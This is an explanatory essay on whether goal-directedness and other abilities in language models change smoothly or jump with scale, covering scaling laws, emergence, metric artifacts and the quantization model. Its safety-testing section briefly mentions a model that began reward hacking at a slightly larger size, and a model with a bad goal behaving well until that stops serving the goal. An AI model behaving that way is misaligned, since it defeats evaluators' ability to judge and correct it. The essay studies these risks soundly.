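# Smooth or sudden: how to tell whether measured goal-directedness jumps as AI models scale

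## Goal-directedness, scale and what counts as a jump

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. AI safety researchers try to measure it in language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, and their measurements change as developers make the models larger or train them for longer. Sometimes the change looks abrupt, as when several models in a series show little sign of pursuing a goal and the next one plainly does.

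There are two competing explanations for curves like that. The first is that the behaviour improved steadily and the scoring rule made this improvement look like a jump. The second is that sudden changes are common in trained models, and smooth curves are misleading because they average over many separate jumps. Researchers developed both explanations for ordinary abilities such as arithmetic. Goals are a harder case because researchers do not agree on what it would mean for a model to have one.

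### Two ways to play tic-tac-toe

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One looks at the rules, searches through the possible continuations and picks the best move. The other looks up each position in a table that lists a move for every case. Under the normal rules they make the same moves, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them play. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the table program keeps making three in a row and loses to any moderately competent opponent.

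Shah's point is that attributing a goal to a system is useful when it lets an observer predict what the system will do in circumstances new to it. Goal-directedness is therefore a matter of degree. A longer table, with entries for the reversed game as well, would handle one change of rules and fail at the next.

The same behaviour can still fit several goals. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from cases like this that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only measures how well some formal model of an agent fits the system. Even if they are right, we can still ask whether scores rise smoothly or jump with scale, because the fit can improve gradually or abruptly. But each curve then applies to one stated goal and one stated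 measure, and a jump on one curve need not appear on another.

### Loss, scaling laws and checkpoints

Developers train a language model by giving it text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. Loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next token. For example, the penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one hundredth.

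Scale means the resources that go into a model: parameters, training data or computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls with scale in a very regular way. For the number of parameters *N*, when data and computation are plentiful, they fitted

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Each doubling of *N* multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Halving the loss by this route alone would take roughly nine thousand times as many parameters. They found power laws of the same kind for data and for computation, and some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law, though "law" is generous. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent theoretical treatment, adds a floor below which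 the loss does not fall, and treats the whole thing as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ from one regime to another.

Instead of comparing finished models of different sizes, one can follow a single model through training by measuring its checkpoints, which are copies saved along the way. Curves across sizes tend to have few, widely spaced points because training a model of each new size takes a lot of compute. Curves across training can be denser because saving another checkpoint takes little extra compute. A change that looks sudden on one kind of curve may look gradual on the other.

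### Emergent abilities, as people saw them in 2022

Some abilities seem to improve suddenly with scale even when loss falls smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' trend would not have predicted it. Typically, performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Wei and colleagues inferred from differences like this that an ability's threshold is not fixed, since better data or training can change it.

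One of their cases shows how flat curves mislead. Even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the suggested change of architecture, so more scale was enough.

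Under the 2022 definition, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and its appearance is surprising. The definition sets no limit on the difference in scale between the models that lack the ability and those that have it. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) review the rival definitions and prefer those that require a new internal mechanism. By that standard, an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Suddenness therefore has to be defined separately from emergence.

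### The width of a jump

A jump is a change concentrated in a much narrower range of scale or training than the surrounding trend would suggest. It need not be a literal discontinuity, which no finite set of models could show.

Suppose a score rises from 10 to 60 as training computation grows from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a range of four factors of ten. One convenient measure of the rise's width is the range of computation over which the score covers the middle 80 percent of the rise, here from 15 to 55. If the score climbed steadily on a logarithmic axis, that part would span 3.2 factors of ten. If the score instead stayed near 10 for a long time and then went from 15 to 55 between 10^23 and 2 × 10^23, that part would span 0.3 of a factor of ten, about a tenth of the steady width. It is fair to call that a jump. If the same climb took from 10^22 to 10^24, the curve would be only somewhat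 steeper than the steady one. The cut-off is a matter of judgement, and it is best to choose it before looking at the curve.

A score with a floor and a ceiling usually follows an S-shaped curve as a model goes from very poor to excellent. The middle of that curve is steep even when nothing sudden has happened, so the expected width for such a score should come from an S-shaped curve.

The choice of axis also affects how sudden a change looks. A change between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens spans one doubling on a logarithmic axis. If a trillion-token run is plotted on a linear axis, the same change takes up 0.25% of the width and looks nearly vertical.

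Gaps in scale between the tested models also limit how well we can distinguish a jump from a gradual improvement. In the Word in Context case, the next PaLM model down from the successful one had 62 billion parameters and used about a tenth of the training computation. The ability could have arrived over a few percent of extra scale or over the whole factor of ten, and results from two models aren't enough to show which. Berti and colleagues describe how the developers of BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests for language models, scored tasks for "breakthroughness", a tendency to improve suddenly at some scale. Any such score depends on how far apart in scale the tested models are.

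### Score, behaviour and mechanism

A jump can occur in the score an evaluator assigns, in the behaviour the evaluator scores, or in the mechanism inside the model that produces the behaviour. A jump in one does not imply a jump in another.

A score can jump even when the ability it measures improves gradually. Wei and colleagues themselves warned that a test that accepts only exact matches can make such gradual gains look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was improving at scales where the ordinary scores were still flat and close to chance.

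Behaviour can jump while the mechanism grows gradually. The best-understood example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns to handle new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 percent.

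The researchers took the finished network apart and found that it turns numbers into rotations around a circle, using five key frequencies. They then went back through training to measure how much the network already relied on this method. They deleted everything except the key frequencies and measured the loss, then deleted only the key frequencies and measured it again. Both losses changed continuously before test accuracy rose. The circle method had been forming throughout the plateau, and test accuracy jumped only when weight decay, a standard pressure towards small parameters, removed the memorised answers. This is a toy network on a toy problem, and nobody has shown that its numbers carry over to large language models, but it does prove that accuracy can jump while the mechanism behind it develops gradually.

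A mechanism can also form quickly while barely changing the overall loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the example of induction heads, which are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that what followed it then will follow again. After "A B C A B", for instance, they predict "C". In the models Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models got sharply better at using earlier context, while the loss curve showed a small bump.

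A model's internals and its behaviour may both change suddenly, but at different times. Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied fine-tuning that alters a model's alignment. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that they found the behaviour shifted well after the peak in the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly training is pushing on the parameters.

### Is a goal a part of the system or a summary of its behaviour?

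It is fairly clear what a mechanism for arithmetic would do, but less clear what a mechanism for goals would do, and expectations about jumps depend partly on what one takes a goal to be. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, describe two views. Goal realism treats a goal as a distinct thing inside the system that explains its behaviour. Goal reductionism, which they defend, treats talk of goals as a way of summarising many behavioural tendencies. On this view, the model learns many heuristics, each triggered by some context, and an observer may find it convenient to describe them together as pursuing something.

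In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a related distinction about how a model's internals might be arranged. A system with "clean" goal-directedness has a goal slot that is separable from a goal-pursuing engine made up of knowledge, planning and other skills. In a "messy" system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of local heuristics and impulses, and the aims are not separate from the abilities. Carlsmith regards this as a spectrum and suspects that humans sit somewhere in the middle, since they can plan for unfamiliar tasks but also take a cookie because they happened to walk past the jar.

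The clean picture makes a sudden change more plausible. The engine could grow for a long time without being directed at any stable aim. A small adjustment to the parameters that fill the slot, or that connect it to the engine, would then redirect all of it, changing behaviour in many unrelated situations at once. In a messy system, the same result would take many separate changes to heuristics, tastes and habits of attention, and if these come at different times, overall goal-directedness rises gradually. Carlsmith makes this argument about training that gives a model a new goal. Applying it to the growth of goal-directedness with scale is a natural but additional step.

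However, realism could be true even if the curve is gentle, and false even if it is sharp. Nanda's network developed about as clean a mechanism as anyone has found, but took thousands of passes to build it. A bundle of tendencies can also improve all at once if they share a prerequisite. For instance, many goal-directed habits depend on keeping track of what has already been done, so a model that became reliable at this would get better at all of them together.

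No one has shown whether current models have a separate goal slot or have goals mixed in with the rest of the network. Belrose and Pope argue that training should not produce a separate slot, because an engine that can pursue any possible goal wastes capacity that a specialised network would use for its task. This is only a weak reason to expect goals to be mixed in, because evolution also selected whole organisms for how well they performed, and they came out highly modular.

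The direct evidence is recent and mixed. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model a list of sub-tasks. They found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that carry an encoding of the next sub-task before the model starts writing it. When they copied the encoding into a program in another language, the model carried out the same operation there in as many as 96 percent of cases. That looks like the distinct inner thing that realists expect. But the model repeatedly recomputes the sub-goal by comparing its instructions with what it has written so far, instead of retaining it. Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that some philosophical accounts would count this as a goal, while an account that requires a single lasting state would not. The sub-tasks also came from the prompt, so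 the parameters contain machinery for following a goal that someone else supplies. Experiments on finished models do not show whether that machinery arrives gradually or suddenly with scale.

### What safety testing assumes

Developers and outside evaluators test current models partly to judge the next ones. This works if changes between models are gradual, so that evaluators can extend a trend, or if sudden changes come with advance warning. Barez and colleagues explain that if a small increase in scale or training can bring a new capability, then tests on intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model, and laws fitted to small models are of little use for predicting that capability in large ones. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Pan and colleagues in which a model with as little as 30 percent more parameters began reward hacking, that is, exploiting flaws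 in the measure of success instead of doing the task.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with a bad goal may behave well for as long as good behaviour serves that goal. A warning might then have to come from the model's internals. This is possible in principle, because mechanisms sometimes form before the behaviour they support, but nearly all the demonstrations so far are retrospective. Barez and colleagues found that researchers had typically identified the warning sign after training and then traced it back through the saved checkpoints.

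## How a scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a jump

A year after Wei and colleagues published their list of emergent abilities, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the models had been improving steadily and that many of the jumps came from scores that give no credit for partly right answers. The argument relies only on the scaling law for loss and a little algebra.

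### From falling loss to a flat score

Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*:

ℓ(N) = (c / N)^a

where *c* and *a* are positive constants. Since loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the right token is

p(N) = exp(−ℓ(N))

and it climbs smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. The exact power law isn't essential, since any smoothly falling loss makes *p* rise smoothly.

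Now suppose that the right answer is *L* tokens long. One evaluator gives a point only if every token is right. If the model's errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or p^L. A second evaluator counts the wrong tokens and finds L(1 − p) of them on average. For a ten-token answer, the numbers are:

| Chance of getting a token right | Loss per token | Expected errors in 10 tokens | Chance that all 10 are right |
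|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.028 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.107 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.349 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.599 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.904 |

Going from 0.60 to 0.70 removes one error on average and adds about two percentage points to the all-or-nothing score. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 also removes one error, but it adds 24 points. The first evaluator may well record a zero for the weakest model, because a model with a 0.6 percent success rate will often get none of the hundred questions right.

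Multiple-choice tests distort progress in a different way. The usual rule gives a point if the right option has the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.10 to 0.49 doesn't change the score, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 earns the whole point. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that a score with a cut-off jumps when the underlying quantity crosses it, however small the steps in which that quantity rises. The average over a whole test jumps only if many questions cross the cut-off at about the same scale. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, they cross at different scales and the average rises gradually.

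The Brier score is a continuous alternative for multiple-choice questions. It is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). Lower scores are better, and small changes in the probabilities produce small changes in the score.

### How narrow a climb the formula allows

The same algebra limits how much a scoring rule can explain. Written out in full, the all-or-nothing score is

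p^L = exp(−L (c / N)^a)

Multiplying the loss by *L* has the same effect as dividing *N* by L^(1/a). On a logarithmic axis, the curve for a ten-token answer is therefore the single-token curve shifted to the right. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* gives the same factor for the delay before an exact-match score becomes visible. To do as well on ten tokens as on one, the model needs ten times as many parameters if *a* is 1, and a hundred times as many if *a* is 0.5.

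The curve looks abrupt mainly because its lower end is flat. Someone who tests a few models sees several scores near zero and then one well above it. But the climb can span a wide range of model sizes. To go from 10 to 90 percent, the model has to grow by a factor of about 22^(1/a), which is 22 if *a* is 1 and nearly 500 if *a* is 0.5. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for average loss, it would have to grow by a factor of more than 10^17.

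So if a score climbs from 10 to 90 percent within a tenfold increase in scale, this formula can explain the rise only if loss on the task's tokens falls with an exponent of about 1.3 or more, far faster than average loss. This is possible, because average loss covers all kinds of text and the digits of a sum are a tiny part of it, but it should be checked before calling a jump a metric artifact.

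### The three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, using four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When they gave credit only for exact answers, scores on the longer answers stayed low and then rose sharply as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer. On this measure, performance improved gradually.

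They also generated more test questions while keeping the exact-match rule. Every model then scored above chance, including the smaller ones that had seemed unable to do the task, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This result is more persuasive than the first in that it shows the small successes the explanation requires without changing what counts as success. Neither result shows that the curve is smooth between the tested sizes, and the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

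The second test was a meta-analysis of BIG-Bench. Many of the models with reported jumps were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues worked from published scores. They reasoned that a real jump in ability should appear under any reasonable metric. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence by an automatic measure, which divides the total rise in a score by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. In Jason Wei's hand-annotated list, emergence appeared under 4 of the 39, and two metrics, exact string match and the multiple-choice rule described above, accounted for more than 92 percent of cases. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each metric, since a widely used metric will tend to account for more cases. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a more direct check on Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. On tasks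 where LaMDA's multiple-choice scores had jumped, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

For the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they instead measured the share of images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the score rose sharply at a certain network size. They got similar results with handwritten characters and digits by requiring a network to classify every image in a group correctly. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI notes that vision researchers don't normally use such harsh metrics, which would explain why nobody had claimed emergence there. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that this is how any particular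 jump in a language model came about.

The paper makes a narrower claim than its title suggests, which is that the same set of outputs can look like a jump under one scoring rule and gradual improvement under another. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have real emergent abilities, and that some reported ones appear to be mirages. They also warn that BIG-Bench, with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, has so many combinations that a few will look like jumps by chance. Stanford HAI's article included a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", a much broader claim that rescoring arithmetic and vision tasks does not come close to establishing.

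### Is partial credit worth measuring?

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but denies that this makes them unimportant. Wei points out that anyone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Edit distance, for example, penalizes missing and extra tokens, so a model can improve its score just by learning how long the answer should be.

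Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses the analogy of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are similar, since a long piece of reasoning fails if one essential step fails. The sharp curve therefore describes something that matters to the user, even when every step improves gradually. Before anyone has solved a task, it may also be unclear which steps to measure.

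I think both sides are right because they are answering different questions. Partial credit is informative about whether something changed suddenly inside the model. To judge when the model will become useful or dangerous, the all-or-nothing score may be the right one, and a smooth partial-credit curve helps only if it predicts that score. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the point for comparisons between countries. The gap between American and Chinese models can grow on one metric and shrink on a similar one, so choosing a metric implies a view about which capability gains matter.

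The argument also has a technical weakness, because the p^L formula assumes that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't. (The expected number of errors, L(1 − p), doesn't need this assumption.) Suppose a model gets 90 percent of tokens right. If its errors are independent, it completes 35 percent of ten-token answers. But if it gets nine answers in ten entirely right and every token of the tenth wrong, it completes 90 percent. In that extreme case, the all-or-nothing score equals *p*, so partial credit would show the same jump. The roughly geometric fall in GPT-3's accuracy suggests that independence is a tolerable approximation for short arithmetic. For longer tasks, where one mistake can make everything after it wrong, evaluators would have to check whether the approximation holds.

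### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

A more serious objection is that some jumps remain under continuous scores. Wei gives the example of a BIG-Bench task, transliterating text into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, likewise told Quanta Magazine that discontinuities remain in the literature even for one-step predictions and continuous metrics.

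Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the most systematic evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, tested checkpoints on twelve datasets, and plotted performance against training loss instead of size. At a given loss, small models did about as well as large ones. Performance improved from the start on eight of the datasets, but on the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, it stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2.

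Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam datasets, MMLU and C-Eval, with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer stayed flat until about the same loss and then rose. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement didn't reflect a better ability to answer the questions. If each of four options is right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, but it is no better at identifying the right answer. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the models didn't score that low until they reached the loss threshold.

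Du and colleagues make the same criticism of the LaMDA result. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smooth curves mostly reflect smaller models becoming less confident in their wrong answers.

This is good evidence that changing the metric doesn't always remove a threshold. It is weaker evidence for a jump in the sense of a change over a narrow range, because performance climbed gradually once loss had passed 2.2. Extrapolation from the flat part of the curve failed to predict that climb. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to one mixture of training text and one way of dividing it into tokens, and Du and colleagues didn't apply continuous metrics to the mathematical problems.

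### Sampling until the model succeeds

Researchers can detect progress beneath a score of zero by giving partial credit, or by keeping the strict rule and sampling many more answers. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses repeated sampling rather than partial credit because a substitute metric doesn't explain why the score people care about rises when it does. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two pass, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The number of successes divided by the number of attempts estimates the success rate, even when that rate is one in tens of thousands.

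This makes a sharper test of the p^L argument possible. Taking logarithms twice turns the all-or-nothing score into

log(−log(score)) = log L + a log c − a log N

which is a straight line when plotted against log N. A longer answer raises the line without bending it. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and found nearly straight lines on HumanEval, a test of writing code, and on two BIG-Bench tasks, including one that researchers often cite as emergent. Using only the models up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that the largest in one series would pass HumanEval on 5.987 percent of attempts. The actual figure was 5.990 percent. Not every prediction was so close: on the task of naming a film from emoji, the same method predicted 0.31 percent and the model achieved 0.26.

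Hu and colleagues then turned to eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, the line bent downwards, meaning that the rate of improvement increased with model size. They call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, the shape was unclear because the smallest models produced no successes even at the limit.

Having many steps can't explain such a bend. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step of a task follows its own power law, the line for the whole task is either straight or bends upwards. It bends upwards when improvement is fast on the easy steps and the hardest step then slows it down. They suggest that a model may contain several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can each solve the task, and that different circuits do best at different model sizes. A curve built from two circuits fitted the data better than a straight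 line, but this is weak support because the curve has four adjustable constants and the line has two. The tests also had only 20 questions per task, and Hu and colleagues call their own validation superficial. Still, improvement on some tasks was speeding up even after PassUntil removed the misleading zeros, which shows that resolution and smoothness are separate matters.

### How the dispute has moved

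Since 2024, much of the argument has shifted from whether jumps are real to whether anyone can predict them. A study led by Schaeffer himself, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), complicates the advice to use continuous metrics. It traces how multiple-choice scores are calculated in five model families. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the right answer among all possible tokens had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90 percent of questions. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the listed options reduced that share to about 40 percent, because a question's score then also depended on the probabilities of the wrong options, which fluctuate with scale too. Switching from accuracy to the Brier score didn't restore the lost predictability, because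 the Brier score is calculated from the rescaled probabilities.

Averaging over questions can also hide changes in performance. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easy ones rose, fell, and then rose steadily. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began its steady rise. Because the flat stretch came from mixing easy and hard questions, a partial-credit score averaged over the same questions could hide the same changes.

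Irregular curves are common even on standard tests. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39 percent). Among the other 28, some showed sudden breakthroughs, while others had curves that were noisy, had no trend or got worse with scale. Some tasks also changed category between studies. For example, scores on one common-sense test went up and down with scale in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The lack of a smooth trend is therefore poor evidence that a task's curve contains a jump.

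*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling without eliminating it. Barez and colleagues agree that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but cite several studies that found sharp changes in continuous metrics, per-example loss and internal representations. They consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect changes in mechanism. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous statistics, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. A single badly chosen score couldn't make them all change together, though the models were small. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing claims of emergence with other metrics, with different prompts, and on easy and hard items separately. It also recommends looking for internal measures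 that change before the score does.

The random seed used in training can affect whether a curve across model sizes shows a jump or a steady climb, which complicates the case for both sides. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 copies of a small transformer at each of several sizes, changing only the seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies split into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful copies grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped at a certain size.

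The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in the answer. So individual models did differ sharply in what they had learned, as believers in emergence would expect. But the size at which one model succeeds needn't be a threshold for the ability. Successful copies first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most copies succeeded.

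They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Retraining it from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they randomly reset its last layer 80 times and continued training each copy on news text mixed with 10 percent MMLU questions. The copies' MMLU scores fell into two clusters, one near zero because those copies couldn't answer in the multiple-choice format, and one at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The loss on the answers also fell into separate clusters, while the distribution of ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak. At 1.5 billion parameters, every copy did about as well as guessing or better. Part of what looks like a jump in knowledge on MMLU may be a jump in handling the format, which could have contributed to the threshold that Du and colleagues found.

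Resetting one layer is a limited substitute for training a large model many times, and nobody has run the full experiment at the scale of frontier models. But most scaling curves contain only one training run at each size. An evaluator can't tell from such a curve whether the models crossed a threshold that every run would cross or one of them happened to land in the successful cluster.

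## How a smooth average can hide many separate jumps

The scoring-rule explanation starts from a smoothly falling loss, but loss is an average over many tokens, and an average can change smoothly while everything in it changes abruptly. A city's electricity use climbs gradually in the evening even though every lamp is either on or off. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models improve in much the same way and showed that this would produce the observed scaling laws.

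### From separate skills to a power law

Their model rests on three hypotheses. The first is that predicting text breaks down into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. The second is that some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness and learns more of them with extra scale. The third is that how often the quanta are used follows a power law, with a few used all the time and a great many hardly ever used.

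To see what follows, number the quanta *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most used to the least. A randomly chosen token needs quantum *k* with probability

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all *k*, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that each token needs exactly one quantum, and that its loss is *b* before the network learns that quantum and *a* afterwards. Only tokens that need an unlearned quantum then cost anything extra, so a network that has learned the first *n* quanta has a mean loss of

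L_n = a + (b − a) × (sum of p_k over all k > n)

For large *n*, an integral approximates the sum:

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

Excess loss therefore falls as n^−α. The exponent is one smaller than that of the frequencies because the loss depends on all the remaining items on the list.

If we also assume that every quantum uses the same number of parameters, then *n* is proportional to *N*, and excess loss falls with model size as N^−α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network must see a fixed number of relevant examples, τ, before it learns a quantum. A training set of *D* examples contains about D × p_k that need quantum *k*, so the last quantum the network learns is the one for which D × p_n = τ. It follows that *n* is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Real networks don't follow these laws exactly, since larger ones also learn more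 from the same data.

A single jump can be too small to notice on a loss curve. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 in a family of language models, which makes ζ(α+1) about 12.6. The 10,000th quantum is then needed for about 4 tokens in a million. If learning it lowers the loss by 5 bits on each of those tokens, so that the model gives the right token 32 times as much probability as before, the mean loss falls by about 0.00002 bits. Learning the next ten thousand quanta, with the same 5-bit reduction per token, lowers the mean loss by about 0.12 bits, in ten thousand steps that are each too small to see. A test set of ten million tokens contains only about 37 that need the 10,000th quantum, so seeing that jump requires knowing which tokens those are.

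The model also explains why some test scores climb steadily and others jump. If a test depends on quanta that are far apart on the list, its score improves a little each time the network learns one. If it depends on a single quantum, or on several close together, its score improves suddenly. In principle, you could forecast when a network will learn a skill if you could estimate how often that skill helps predict the training text.

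*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the idea of quanta to explain why an architecture that can express more kinds of computation should also learn more efficiently, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for training that repeats a limited stock of text. Both papers assume that quanta exist, so their success is at most indirect evidence that they do.

### Five hundred parity problems

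Michaud and colleagues first checked that the mechanism can work in a neural network. They built a dataset of 500 subtasks in which each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits, and exactly one of them is on, which identifies the subtask. The other 100 are task bits. Each subtask has its own hidden set of three task bits, and the right answer is their parity, meaning whether an odd number of them are on. The subtask frequencies followed a power law, with α = 0.4. Parity suits the purpose because a network that has found only two of the three positions still does no better than guessing.

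The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer of between 10 and 500 neurons, and in separate runs they varied the amount of training data from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of the subtasks' frequency, and the mean loss over all 500 subtasks fell as a smooth power law. The curves across network sizes were noisier than those across amounts of data, perhaps because a network's random starting point affects which subtasks it learns.

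So a smooth scaling law can consist entirely of jumps. But this dataset was built to satisfy the three hypotheses, so the result doesn't show whether the scaling laws of language models also consist of jumps.

### Individual tokens in Pythia

For natural text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a series of open models from the research group EleutherAI. They recorded the loss of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), on each of about 10 million tokens. The mean loss of the six smallest followed a power law with the exponent of 0.083 used above. The largest model didn't fit the trend, and they left it out of the calculation.

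In the simplest version of the theory, every token has a loss of either *b* or *a*. A histogram of losses would have two peaks, and tokens would move from the high-loss peak to the low-loss one as models grew. In the real histogram, losses close to zero are by far the most common, and larger models have more of them, but the remaining losses spread over a wide range instead of forming a second peak. Most of the mean comes from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits. This is evidence against only the simplest version, because some tokens are harder to predict than others even for a model with all the relevant knowledge. *a* and *b* should therefore vary between tokens, which would blur the peaks.

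The curves for individual tokens are more of a problem. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size. On most, it fell at several sizes, often gradually. Michaud and colleagues described the difference with two terms from genetics. A monogenic token depends on one quantum, as some inherited diseases depend on one gene, while a polygenic token benefits from many quanta that arrive at different scales. For example, predicting the next word in a conversation between physicists might take grammar, a sense of the topic and a particular fact.

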